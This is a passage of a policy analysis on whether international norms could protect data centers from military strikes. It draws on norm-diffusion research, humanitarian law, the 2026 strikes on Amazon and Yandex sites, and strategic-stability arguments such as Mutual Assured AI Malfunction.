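"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" (1998), by Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how governments come to accept norms such as prohibitions. Advocates persuade a first group of governments, and once roughly a third of all states have adopted the norm, others join quickly because they care about their reputation. Eventually officials stop debating it. Norms spread more easily if they are clear and resemble norms that people already accept.

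Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink argue in *Activists Beyond Borders* (1998) that advocacy campaigns do best when the issue involves bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people and a short chain of causes connects the harm to someone responsible. Charli Carpenter later studied campaigns that never got going. Children born of wartime rape are as innocent as anyone, yet the large human rights organizations hardly took up their cause. She concluded that a campaign's success depends heavily on whether a few influential organizations adopt the issue, and that the nature of the harm doesn't determine whether they do.

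Richard Price's *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997) argues that the cruelty of gas can't explain why armies came to treat it as unusable, since shells and bullets killed far more soldiers in the First World War. Price attributes the taboo partly to historical accident. Governments banned shells filled with asphyxiating gas in 1899, before any army had used them in battle, and later campaigners could build on that ban. The rule also covers all gas, whatever the amount and whoever the victims. The economist Thomas Schelling had similarly argued that "no gas" is easy to understand, while "some gas" invites arguments about how much, where and against whom.

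There are two good objections to Price. First, fear of retaliation may explain why the European powers did not use gas against one another's troops in the Second World War. Italy had used it a few years earlier in Ethiopia, which couldn't retaliate in kind. Second, a clear rule can fail. A 1930 treaty forbade submarines to sink merchant ships without first getting the crew to safety. This was one of the most precise rules in the law of war, and the United States abandoned it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Jeffrey Legro compared submarine warfare, bombing and gas in that war and found that each military's preferred way of fighting explained its conduct better than the strength of the prohibition did.

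In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald examines why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons against North Vietnam or Iraq. Neither country had any, so deterrence alone can't easily explain it. She thinks officials came to see nuclear weapons as unacceptable, and that each crisis in which they weren't used strengthened the expectation that they wouldn't be. Others doubt that the aversion is that strong. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino (2013) asked Americans to choose between a nuclear and a conventional strike on a terrorist laboratory. Fewer than one in five preferred the nuclear strike when both would work equally well, but about half did when it was twice as likely to succeed.

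This literature covers prohibitions that mostly succeeded, so its conditions are better read as factors that help than as requirements. Data centers meet these conditions poorly.

| Condition | Hospitals | Data centers | Reason for the data centers' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodily harm to innocent people | Met | Barely met | The harm runs through lost services |
| Clear line | Mostly met | Not met | An army may rent space without anyone outside knowing |
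| Recognizable object | Met | Partly met | A large campus is easy to find, but small sites can occupy a few floors of an office block |
| Advocates | Met | Partly met | Some civil society groups, and cautiously the ICRC, but no government |
| Tradition of non-use | Partly met | Not met | Armed forces hit or damaged at least nineteen sites in 2026 |

Bodily harm could become a stronger argument for protecting data centers. SMEX describes a hospital that loses its patient records and kills someone by giving them the wrong medication. This could happen, but the drone strike would cause the death only indirectly, through a server, the hospital's software and a tired nurse, and at each step somebody could have prevented it, for instance by keeping a paper chart. Campaigners would have trouble explaining that simply. Still, one well-documented case with named victims might do more to build support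 for a norm than any number of failed card payments.

The lack of government support is a bigger handicap. The joint statement on Barakah gained the support of more than 64 states, about a third of the UN's 193 members, within two weeks. Cloud companies are awkward advocates because they would be seeking immunity for their own buildings while some of them sell services to armies. Their public efforts so far are more modest. In the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *ICRC Digital Emblem Industry Pledge*, technology companies promise to promote a digital sign for the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which would not cover ordinary commercial servers.

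### Drawing a line around civilian servers

Supporters of a norm might be able to make clear which data centers are protected, though they can't create a tradition of non-use by announcing one. They could list civilian data centers in a register, mark them with a sign, or put civilian work in buildings that armies don't use.

Governments have tried a register before. The 1954 convention offered "special protection" to monuments on an international list, provided they stood at an adequate distance from large industrial centers and important military objectives such as ports and main railway lines. Few great monuments meet that condition. States listed little more than Vatican City and a handful of storage refuges, and Cambodia's application in 1972 failed because several governments didn't recognize the government that had applied. Data centers would also have trouble meeting the distance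 requirement, since operators build near power lines and fiber routes.

The 1999 protocol replaced this with a more practical arrangement. A state that wants "enhanced protection" for a site declares that it will not use the site for military purposes or to shield military sites. A similar declaration could work for a data center. Auditors might find it easier to check who pays for the computing than to inspect the servers, though an army could still hide its use by renting through a reseller.

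Telling an attacker where a protected site is doesn't guarantee that the attacker will spare it. Médecins Sans Frontières had given American forces the coordinates of its hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, before an American gunship destroyed it in October 2015 and killed at least 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for another building. In Syria, the UN gave Russia the locations of hospitals, and bombs later hit some of them. A register of protected sites helps an army that wants to avoid mistakes, but other armies can use it to find targets.

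A norm protecting data centers would have its clearest boundary if civilian and military systems were physically separate, as the law already requires of defenders where feasible. The norm would be most persuasive for services that already have special legal protection. Zhou (2026), an ICRC legal adviser, writes in *Upholding IHL protections against the risks of ICT activities in armed conflict* that the special protection of objects indispensable to survival must extend to the data and digital infrastructure they need to function. (ICT stands for information and communication technologies.) Zhou considers it an open question how such protection should work in practice, both for these objects and for medical services.

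Read broadly, that would protect almost every commercial cloud site, because almost every one has a clinic or a water company among its customers, and armies would never accept it. But a building that held only hospital records, emergency dispatch and the controls for water pumps could claim protection on a ground that governments have accepted for decades, so its supporters wouldn't need to invent a new category. The operator would need at least two such buildings far apart. Otherwise, an enemy who ignored the norm could disable every hospital in the region with one missile.

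The ICRC's digital emblem is the nearest thing to a protective sign for servers. The ICRC has worked on it since 2020 and presented a prototype on 9 July 2026, according to GZH's *Cruz Vermelha cria 'emblema digital' para ampliar proteção humanitária ao ciberespaço* (2026). *Red Cross plans digital emblem to protect humanitarian services from cyberattacks* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026) describes the emblem as a cryptographic signature rather than a picture. It certifies that a system belongs to the ICRC, a national Red Cross or Red Crescent society, or a civilian or military health service. A hacker's software could check the signature before attacking.

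The emblem doesn't block an attack. The ICRC's *IHL's lighthouse* (2026) compares it to the painted emblems, which "are not shields", and ICRC legal adviser Samit D'Cunha told reporters that the goal is to make an existing protection visible. A red cross on a roof marks a building where special rules apply, but a sign for civilian servers would mark only a civilian object, like nearly every other building in the city. The main lesson for data centers is that such a sign would need a special rule behind it, which its supporters don't have.

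The technical side looks easier. *Digital Emblems* (Fainchtein, Linker and colleagues, 2026), a draft for the body that sets internet standards, defines a digital emblem as a way for an asset to signal that it should be protected or treated in a specific way under some "normative framework". By that definition, the same technology could carry a mark for data centers. But Ermert reported in *DIEM* that even for humanitarian organizations, work on the standard started late because of a disagreement about how narrow the group of beneficiaries should be. The size of the group matters because a sign loses its value as more people use it, and pilots would stop believing a red cross if every warehouse in a port carried one.

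Someone also has to decide who may carry the sign. La Télé's *CICR : phase d'opérationnalisation d'un emblème humanitaire numérique* (2026) reports that the ICRC has yet to settle who would certify a humanitarian organization. For a data center in a country at war, the obvious certifier is that country's government, but the enemy won't trust it. A neutral auditor might be more credible if both sides let it in.

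A cryptographic signature also can't stop a drone whose operator never connects to the server. Marking a data center as protected from physical attack would require a painted roof or a list of coordinates, and signs can backfire. Serb-led forces shelled the old town of Dubrovnik in 1991 although blue shields marked its monuments, and some people who worked to protect heritage in the Yugoslav wars came to believe that the shields attracted attacks.

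### The case against a new category

At a meeting in Geneva on 3 November 2026, ICRC president Mirjana Spoljaric said, "We don't need stricter rules," and asked instead for political commitment to the existing ones, Arab News reported. The ICRC's *Attacks on the medical mission* (2026) similarly argues that states are often very good at writing laws but very poor at enforcing them. Armies attack hospitals even though a treaty and a famous emblem protect them and almost no one openly opposes that protection. It is hard to see why a new rule for data centers would work better.

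New categories have other drawbacks. Naming specific exceptions encourages people to read the general rule as weaker for whatever the list leaves out, which is what Pakistan feared about a narrow ban on attacking nuclear sites. Negotiations could also reopen the old rules at a bad time, because several of the governments taking part would be ones that have spent recent years stretching those rules.

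This argument seems decisive for data centers that serve only civilians, because attacking them is already illegal. It is weaker for shared ones, because even perfect compliance would leave a building exposed to attack if an army ran its targeting software there. The ICRC doesn't reject all new limits. In its July 2026 working paper, *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict*, it asks governments to consider whether increasingly autonomous cyber capabilities call for additional ones. For data centers, it asks only for a shared understanding of the risks and for practical measures such as separating military from civilian systems.

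SMEX goes further and says that data centers should not be lawful targets. Its demands are less absolute, because it also wants governments, operators and the companies that rent from them to take precautions so that data centers don't become lawful targets. It asks for a firewall between military and civilian uses, through regulation and company policy, and for openness about what happens inside. Its director, Mohamad Najem, compares data centers to the electric grid and sewage systems. The sewage comparison is more useful for a campaign because people fall ill when sewage systems fail, but it fits a water company's control servers far better than a streaming service's servers.

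Governments have taken a small step toward protecting such places, but haven't created a new protected category. In 2024 an international Red Cross conference, which includes the states party to the Geneva Conventions, called on warring parties to protect infrastructure that serves several countries, including the technical infrastructure essential to the internet. The resolution, which the ICRC reproduces, gives undersea cables and satellite networks as examples. The ICRC's July paper repeats those examples and adds data centers. But the resolution calls for protection "consistent with their international legal obligations", so it doesn't oblige an army to spare anything it could lawfully attack before.

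Jordan scheduled the next step, a conference on the law of war, for 7 December 2026 at the Dead Sea. The European Union welcomed the conference's political declaration in advance, according to Ammon News' *EU Commissioner praises Jordan's leadership in defending international humanitarian law*. Libnanews' *La Croix-Rouge appelle à protéger les secours avant la conférence de Jordanie* reports that, a few days before the conference, the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement passed a resolution that creates no new treaty and asks governments and armed groups to apply existing rules.

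More than 160 states had taken part in drafting guidelines for the conference. According to Süddeutsche Zeitung's *160 Staaten wollen Einhaltung des Kriegsrechts verbessern*, they cover water, electricity and medical care, and propose protective zones around important facilities. A zone keeps troops and guns away from a waterworks, but it does little for a data center whose military customer connects from 500 kilometers away. Data centers would benefit more from another proposal, which asks states to get better at verifying information about possible military targets. Iran said it had struck Amazon's buildings in March to find out what they were for.

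## Economic dependence as a ground for protecting data centers

Hospitals and waterworks have special protection because people depend on them, and people depend on data centers too. When the building that runs their software burns down, a bank's customers can't pay and a shop can't take orders. An economic argument for sparing data centers could run like this:

1. Many people, companies and governments rely on services that run in a given data center.
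2. Destroying the building interrupts those services and can destroy data for good.
3. Some of the people harmed have no part in the war, and some of them live in other countries.
4. Their governments therefore want the building to survive, whoever owns it.
5. If enough governments want that, they can sustain a norm against attacking such buildings, as they have for reactors.

*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Zachary Kallenborn, a researcher at King's College London, recently co-wrote a study of "globally critical infrastructure", a category that includes data centers and undersea cables. The study treats these sites as choke points for an adversary who wants to disrupt an economy, so economic dependence gives an adversary a reason to attack a site as well as giving bystanders a reason to protect it.

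### Who lost what in 2026

| Site | Services lost | Recovery | Lost for good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Emirates | Bank apps, payments, ride-hailing, food delivery | Days, for services that moved | Data kept only in one of three zones |
| Amazon, Bahrain | The whole region, from April | Still offline in September | Data that customers had not moved |
| Yandex, Russia | Payments, taxis, maps, email, court filings | About two weeks for key services | 2.84% of affected client data |

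In the Emirates, Nagraj reported in *UAE banks and financial companies 'operating normally', Central Bank says* (2026), Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank took 48 hours to restore its mobile app. The bank didn't name a cause, but Abuwasel lists it among the companies that reported outages after the strikes. The food-delivery company Talabat, the ride-hailing company Careem and several payment and trading apps were working again within days, some of them running from Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. The business news service EnterpriseAM, which reported this, had to move its own website and restore missing data by hand.

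Bahrain shows how much a few weeks of notice can matter. After the March strike damaged one Amazon zone there, the company advised customers to leave. Most did so before a second zone failed in April and took the region offline, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. Customers who stayed lost any data they had stored only in Bahrain. Amazon said the damage was more than its system of spare capacity could withstand, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026).

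The Yandex outage affected many more people. Its taxi and delivery services have 60.6 million users a month and its cloud has 64,000 corporate clients, according to Centrum.cz's *Drony ochromily ruský Google Yandex, lidé přestali vidět peníze na účtech* (2026). Users of Yandex Pay could no longer see their balances, and rumors spread that their savings had vanished. Yandex correctly replied that the money was "not physically in the data center". Taxi drivers and couriers couldn't withdraw their earnings, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). Two government systems, one for veterinary certificates and one for tracking pesticides, also switched to emergency mode. Russian farmers use the pesticide system to warn beekeepers before they spray, according to The Insider. The agency in charge blamed a power cut in the Vladimir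 region and didn't say whether it used Yandex's cloud.

Estimates of the cost are rough. Leonid Konik, who runs the publisher ComNews Group, told Vedomosti that a complete stop would cost Yandex about 4 billion roubles a day, its average daily revenue in 2025 (*Какой ущерб бизнесу могли принести атаки на дата-центры «Яндекса»*, 2026). He thought the real loss was far lower because services were only partly down. But his figure leaves out what Yandex's clients lost. The clothing brand Fable put its shortfall at about 20% of expected revenue, and the agency Pro Adventure, which had no backup, may have lost a ten-year-old website and its contact database (Klerk.ru, *Бизнес потерял до 20% выручки после сбоев в инфраструктуре Яндекса*, 2026). Yandex withdrew its 2026 financial forecast, but its shares fell by only about 1.3% (UA.News, *Yandex withdraws 2026 forecast after strikes on data centers*,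 2026), so investors don't seem to have expected a lasting disaster.

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and stopped work at banks and hospitals in many countries. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the failure cost the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion, about a tenth of the roughly $50 billion they take in each day. A single strike on a data center would probably cost less, because the update could crash a company's backup machines as well as its main ones, wherever they were. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima nuclear accident, including compensation and cleanup, at 21.5 trillion yen, then about $190 billion, or 35 times the CrowdStrike figure.

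Losses from the Yandex strikes reached countries outside the war. The Insider found disruptions in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Belarus and Armenia. ABC Color's *Ataque ucraniano contra Yandex afecta servicios en varios países postsoviéticos* (2026) adds Turkey and Serbia, and reports people in Yerevan losing access to public transport timetables. In Kazakhstan, passengers who couldn't order a Yandex taxi turned to its rival inDrive, where some fares rose from 900 to 2,600 tenge. A pizza chain couldn't take online orders until the evening, according to Profit.kz's *Масштабный сбой оставил казахстанцев без такси и привычных цифровых сервисов* (2026).

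Outages do harm foreign bystanders, but in these countries the harm was mostly inconvenience, and much of it passed within a day. Kazakhstan's digital ministry responded by assuring users that their personal data was safe. There is no sign that it protested to Kyiv, whereas many governments outside the war had condemned the strike on Barakah.

### Copies abroad and laws that keep data at home

How much a customer loses depends largely on where copies of its data are kept. Ukrainian law required government data to stay in the country until parliament changed the law shortly before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022. Ministries and banks then copied their systems to servers abroad. Much of Ukraine's digital infrastructure now runs on Amazon's cloud and can move to another country after a strike, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russian data centers, disrupting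 Russian apps and services*. Estonia prepared in peacetime by opening a "data embassy" in Luxembourg to hold copies of its most important state records.

Russia requires companies to store data inside the country. Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group told the Associated Press that this made Russia's infrastructure "relatively easier to take down", ABC News reported. Yandex had also concentrated its cloud platform in four data centers. By 11 October, two of its zones were down, and some databases in the remaining zones were read-only.

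Clients who had used Yandex's backup tools lost no data, the company told Vedomosti. Yandex now turns backups on by default for new virtual machines, though clients can switch them off. Backups inside Russia are still within reach of Ukrainian drones, and TechRadar reports that some Russian companies have become interested in hosting their work in Kazakhstan.

The Gulf states also have strict rules about keeping customer data in the country. Within ten days of the March strikes, the Emirati central bank gave banks short-term permission to use foreign data centers, according to Semafor's *UAE banks move data abroad following Iran strikes* (2026). No other Gulf state had done so by then. Abuwasel points out that a company moving its data abroad in an emergency may break the law that made it store the data locally.

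Copies of data abroad don't help people who can't reach them, such as the roughly 100,000 Ukrainian households that lost their local network, and with it their internet connection, in September. Storing data at home doesn't protect a country from strikes elsewhere either. Kazakhstan's user records were on working servers, but Yandex told MGorod (*Сервисы Яндекс Go временно не работают в Казахстане*) that it divides its computing among several countries, so a failure in one can interrupt services in another.

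Copies also need spare machines to run on. Yandex lost about 115 megawatts of capacity in a country where unmet demand already stood at 150 to 200 megawatts, according to Kommersant's *Цели обработки данных* (2026). Yandex opened a new zone in 13 days, which it says normally takes months, but one industry source expected replacement equipment to take up to half a year. If an attacker destroys several large sites in a week, all their customers will need spare servers at once. The objection that copies reduce the harm is therefore strong for a single strike but weaker for a campaign of strikes.

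A strike on a data center seldom does severe harm to foreigners, which weakens the economic argument for protection. If the law requires a country to keep all its data at home, a strike does more damage, but most of the victims are the country's own citizens, so foreign governments have little reason to object. When a cloud company spreads its work over many countries, a strike on one site harms foreigners too, but the other sites help them recover. Bahrain may be an exception, since a foreign company that had kept the only copy of its data there would have lost it.

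### Damage that the attacker wants

An attacker who wants to hurt the enemy's economy has a reason to choose the data center on which it depends most. RUSI's analysts think Iran chose American companies in the Gulf partly because technology companies drive the American stock market, so hitting them might hurt Donald Trump's economic agenda. (Amazon's shares rose by about 3% after the March strikes. Analysts expected customers to buy more backup capacity, much of it from Amazon.)

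Radiation is different because it falls on people the attacker may want to spare, including his own. Let $V$ be the military value of destroying a site, $E$ the harm to the enemy's economy and $B$ the harm to bystanders. Let $g$ be what the attacker gains from each unit of $E$, and $c$ what each unit of $B$ costs him in lost support or retaliation. A strike is worthwhile if

$$V + gE > cB$$

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that $V$ is 5, $E$ is 50, $B$ is 5, $g$ is 0.3 and $c$ is 0.5. The left side is 20 and the right side is 2.5. The attacker would hold back only if $B$ exceeded 40, so bystanders would have to lose nearly as much as the enemy. A data center that serves mostly one country can't meet that condition, but a reactor can, because a large release of radioactive material harms many people outside the enemy's country.

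Backups have a limited effect on this result. If they halve both kinds of harm, the left side falls to 12.5 and the right side to 1.25. The strike is less rewarding but still worthwhile, and harm to bystanders matters even less to the decision. Backups can protect a data center by reducing what an attacker gains from striking it, but this protection does not depend on a norm.

The law of war already forbids armies to destroy civilian objects just to impoverish the enemy, but that is a reason to enforce the ordinary rules, not a new ground for protecting data centers. A better reply is that $c$ depends on who the bystanders are. Ukraine relies on European governments for weapons and money, so a Ukrainian strike that stopped card payments in Germany would harm Ukraine far more than one that stopped taxis in Almaty. Economic dependence could restrain an attacker if the people who depend on the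 site are the ones whose help the attacker needs.

### Unequal dependence

Even a country without reactors has reason to fear fallout from one next door, but a country with little connection to the global cloud has much less to fear from an outage. Iran has no data centers comparable to those it hit, and Russia has spent years replacing foreign services with its own, so neither would lose much if an Amazon region in Europe went offline.

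Connections to the world economy don't guarantee restraint either. Much of Iran's foreign trade goes through the Emirates, so Iranian merchants may have been among the people who couldn't pay or receive money in March. If Iranian officials considered those losses, they evidently decided the attack was worth it.

AI training sites have the weakest economic claim to protection, because when a training run stops, researchers wait or start again somewhere else, and the public may never hear about it. After the strike on its unfinished site at Balakovo, Sberbank said its services were running normally. Yandex's three supercomputers made up 73% of Russia's supercomputing power, according to a source quoted by Kommersant, who put the cost of restoring them at several hundred billion roubles. Yandex has since said that the machines survived. Even if that estimate was right, most of the loss would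 have fallen on Yandex and Russia's AI ambitions. The taxi passengers suffered because the same buildings also ran ordinary cloud services.

An AI data center that runs finished models for customers is more like a general cloud site than a training site is. If a hospital uses a model to read scans, or an insurer uses one to handle claims, an outage stops that work the same day. The owner can copy the model to another site, but running it there takes specialized processors, which may already be busy. The economic argument for protection is therefore stronger for these sites than for training sites. However, many buildings will do both jobs, and an attacker can't easily tell which job a building is doing at a given time.

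### Hospitals and payments

There is good evidence that patients can die when hospitals lose the networked software they rely on, and supporters of a norm can cite it in reply to those who point to pizza and taxis and call the harm trivial. A 2025 study in the journal *JAMA Network Open* measured the internet connections of 2,232 American hospitals during the CrowdStrike failure and found disruptions at 759 of them. Hannah Neprash and two fellow economists estimated that ransomware attacks on hospitals, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment, killed between 42 and 67 patients covered by Medicare, the American health insurance program mainly for people over 65, from 2016 to 2021. In London, a hospital trust concluded that a long wait for a blood test result, caused by a 2024 cyberattack on the company that ran its laboratories, had contributed to a patient's death.

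This evidence supports only part of the economic argument. Ransomware locks a hospital's own machines and often its backups, whereas a hospital whose records are in a bombed cloud site may have a working copy in another region. Nobody seems to have publicly traced a death to the data center strikes of 2026. Where lives depend on a hospital's servers, the special protection the law already gives medical services is a better ground for protecting them than economic dependence.

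Payments affect far more people and have no special protection. Yandex told Vedomosti that its engineers restored access to money, transfers and payments before loans and transaction histories. Shops can take cash for a day or two if their customers have it. The greater danger is panic, because people who think their savings have vanished may try to withdraw money from other banks too, and a bank run can outlast the outage that started it and spread to other countries.

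### Submarine cables

Governments have protected shared communications on economic grounds before. The 1884 Convention for the Protection of Submarine Telegraph Cables, signed in Paris, made it a punishable offense to break a cable on the high seas deliberately or through negligence. Each state had to punish offenders on its own ships, and a warship could stop a ship from another member state that it suspected of breaking a cable and check its papers. Governments agreed to this because merchants and newspapers in many countries used the same few cables.

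Under Article 15, the convention did not restrict belligerents' freedom of action. Governments wanted to protect the cables from fishermen and anchors, but they also wanted to be able to cut an enemy's cables in wartime.

They used that freedom. The United States cut a British company's cables in 1898, during its war with Spain, and Britain cut Germany's cables in the English Channel on the first day of their war in 1914. The British company sought compensation from the United States, but an arbitration tribunal rejected its claim in 1923. Abuwasel explains that the company's concessions required it to carry Spanish official messages, and expects cloud companies' claims over the 2026 strikes to fail for similar reasons.

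The convention had modest success in peacetime. In 1959 an American warship boarded a Soviet trawler under it after several Atlantic cables broke. Enforcement still depends mainly on the state whose flag a ship flies, which may be reluctant to prosecute.

The Hague Regulations of 1907 gave cables slightly more protection in war. An occupying army may not seize or destroy a cable that connects occupied territory with a neutral country except in absolute necessity, and it must pay compensation when peace is made. The rule protects cables because neutrals use them, which is a limited form of the economic argument, but it covers only occupied territory.

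### Financial data

Maurer, Levite and Perkovich (2017), in *Toward a Global Norm Against Manipulating the Integrity of Financial Data*, proposed a rule that would apply in war as well as peace. States would promise not to manipulate the data or algorithms of financial institutions, wherever they are stored, and to help stop attacks coming from their territory when another state asks. A state that refused to help would attract suspicion, so victims wouldn't have to prove alone who was responsible.

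The three argued that a cyberattack on a power grid mostly harms one country and its neighbors, whereas corrupted bank records could cause a bankruptcy that shakes the whole financial system. For bank records, integrity matters more than availability, because a bank that loses a server can restore a copy, but a bank with false entries may not know which copy to trust. They left availability for the G20, the group of major economies, to study later. Their rule would therefore not forbid a drone strike that burns a bank's servers without altering its records.

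The G20's leaders did not adopt the commitment at their July 2017 summit. According to the Global Solutions Initiative's *Promoting global financial resilience against cyber threats through an operational collaboration model*, the G7, the G20 and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have since stressed norms to protect finance, particularly from attacks on data integrity.

There is some evidence that states hold back without a formal promise. The New York Times reported in 2009 that American officials had dropped a plan to freeze Iraqi bank accounts by cyberattack before the 2003 invasion, partly because they feared damage to banks elsewhere. But in June 2017 Russian military hackers released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data at Ukrainian banks and then spread to companies around the world, including Russian ones. In 2025 a hacking group that researchers often link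 to Israel said it had destroyed the data of Iran's Bank Sepah. Sanctions had already cut that bank off from most of the world's financial system, so the attack could do little harm abroad.

Another problem with the proposal is that states do not depend equally on the global economy. Maurer and colleagues conceded that a few states detached from it might attack anyway, and hoped that the others would respond together.

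### What an economic norm could cover

Economic dependence is the strongest ground for protecting data centers that run international payment and settlement systems. Many countries use these systems, the attacker's own trade may depend on them, and a failure can spread. Governments could extend the 2017 proposal, which covers altering records, to cover destroying the data centers that hold them. The case is much weaker for a national payment system that few foreigners use.

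Neutral states and their companies also have a reasonable claim to protection for their data. Governments could adapt the 1907 cable rule so that an army could destroy a data center holding such data only in absolute necessity and would owe compensation afterwards. For this to work, governments would need to know where their data is. RUSI's analysts say that most states can't tell which critical services depend on which cloud sites, so a government may not learn that it depends on a data center until after the center is destroyed.

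Shared commercial clouds are the hardest case because they serve the most bystanders but also have military customers, which give an attacker a lawful reason to strike. A cloud company could publish how many countries depend on each site without naming its clients, and governments could agree that above a certain number, an attacker must choose a less destructive method. Armies would probably demand an exception for sites that run targeting software, which would cover many of the sites that most need protection.

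The norm would leave out most AI training campuses and unfinished data centers, along with national clouds that serve few people abroad. Yandex's sites would be borderline, since their loss affected at least five other countries but did little lasting harm there.

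## Strategic stability as a ground for protecting data centers

Economic dependence gives outsiders a reason to want some data centers left alone, but not the AI campuses that worry governments most. The argument from strategic stability covers those campuses and doesn't depend on outsiders. Two rivals with nuclear weapons might spare each other's AI data centers because each fears that an attack could escalate.

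The argument has four steps:

1. The United States and China lead in AI, and both have nuclear weapons.
2. A missile strike on one country's data centers would be an attack on its territory, and it might answer with a larger one.
3. A government that expects such a strike has reason to act early, by hiding its work, rushing it or attacking first.
4. Both countries are therefore safer if each promises not to attack the other's AI data centers, even if neither trusts what the other is building there.

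Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organization, makes a similar proposal in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. (Superintelligence is AI far better than people at almost every mental task.) He suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, but he sees the commitments as a base for further steps.

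In September 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report that raised military strikes on Chinese data centers as a way to stop China from being first to build AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. According to the automated summary in the OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), critics widely called the idea reckless.

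### How a strike could lead to a wider war

Ukraine's October strikes on Yandex partly test the claim about escalation. Ukraine bombed buildings that housed much of a nuclear power's supercomputing capacity, and Russia went on fighting with conventional weapons. But Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and Russia's survival didn't depend on those machines. An exchange of strikes between Washington and Beijing over a system that either government thought decisive could escalate further.

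Fear of war with a nuclear power already gives campuses on American or Chinese soil much of the protection that a norm would. The Modern War Institute expects both countries to keep most of their data centers at home, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. Campuses abroad don't have that protection. In May 2025 Donald Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centers in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*. An enemy could hit one without touching American territory, as Iran did with Amazon's sites. This carries less risk of escalation, so the argument from stability is weakest for the sites easiest to attack.

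Fear for its own data centers doesn't give a government the reason to strike first that worried planners during the Cold War. Back then, a first strike might destroy the missiles that the enemy would otherwise fire back. Bombing the enemy's data centers leaves its missiles intact, so a government can't protect its own data centers that way. Fear of a strike can still do damage in other ways, for instance if companies hide their training runs or cut short their safety tests to finish sooner.

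States would be tempted to strike first mainly because they fear a rival's AI. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether states might go to war to secure the advantages of AGI or to deny them to others. A promise not to bomb data centers would not reduce that fear. A government would have the most reason to break the promise when it believed its rival was months away from unbeatable weapons, which is also when the promise would matter most.

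Mazarr replies that no such moment is likely to come. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with many gains taking years to become usable weapons or products. If he is right, a rival's latest advance is never worth a war and the promise is fairly easy to keep, but it probably won't hold if progress comes in a sudden jump. The case for this kind of norm therefore depends on a forecast about technology that governments can't check in advance.

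### The promise not to interfere with satellites

Governments have protected things for the sake of stability before. On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited each country to a small number of interceptors against incoming missiles. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its soil, so each side monitored the other using what Article XII calls "national technical means of verification", chiefly photographic satellites. Each promised not to interfere with the other's means while they were being used for verification, and not to deliberately hide things from them.

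The promise held through the rest of the Cold War, as far as anyone has shown, because both countries gained from it. Each needed its own satellites to count the other's missiles. Disabling one of the other's satellites in peacetime would have brought little military benefit and made the other side suspect an attempt to hide cheating. The promise also restricted them little, since both could still build anti-satellite weapons and test them on their own targets, as the Soviet Union did until 1982 and the United States did in 1985.

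In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty didn't allow it. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. The two countries never fought each other directly, so nobody knows whether the promise would have held during a war.

The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, repeated the promise, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and the treaty expired in February 2026. The promise remains in force between the two countries through a 1974 treaty that limits underground nuclear tests. China and the United States have never had a nuclear arms treaty of this kind. China, India and Russia have destroyed their own satellites in tests since 2007. Satellites now help armies find targets as well as count missiles, and in 2022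 a Russian diplomat warned at the UN that commercial satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets.

The ABM Treaty is an awkward precedent for protecting AI data centers because it protected the satellites used to verify compliance but deliberately left cities exposed. It allowed so few interceptors that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could hope to launch a nuclear attack and block the retaliation. People who want to spare data centers can compare them to the satellites, but people who think AI projects are safer when rivals can stop them will compare them to the cities.

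Most AI data centers are poorly comparable to satellites that photograph missile silos, because those satellites reassure both sides, while a campus that trains a powerful model reassures only its owner. The comparison works for a smaller group of sites that process early-warning signals or the data governments use to check an arms agreement. Destroying one of these sites would deprive a nuclear power of that information, and it might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. That misunderstanding would harm both countries, even during a conventional war.

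A norm protecting only those sites would be well justified but narrow. Governments run many such systems in their own facilities, and would have to keep them separate from the software that selects targets. They would also have to tell the enemy where the sites are, which would carry the same risk as the lists that India and Pakistan exchange.

### The case for leaving AI projects open to attack

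The opposing view starts from the same fear of instability and reaches the opposite conclusion. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), argue that rivals of a country racing toward superintelligence would be in danger whatever happened. If the country kept control of the system, it could dominate them. If it lost control, the system might kill everyone. Rivals would therefore disable the project before it finished, and a government that expected this would have less reason to start. (Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI.)

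Strategic stability is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). "Superintelligence Strategy" argues that MAIM already describes the situation between the great powers and that governments should maintain it. Its ladder of responses runs from espionage through covert interference and open cyberattacks to physical strikes, and then to wider hostilities. The paper calls physical strikes "likely unnecessary" and recommends that each side make its ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes limited sabotage for the start of a war.

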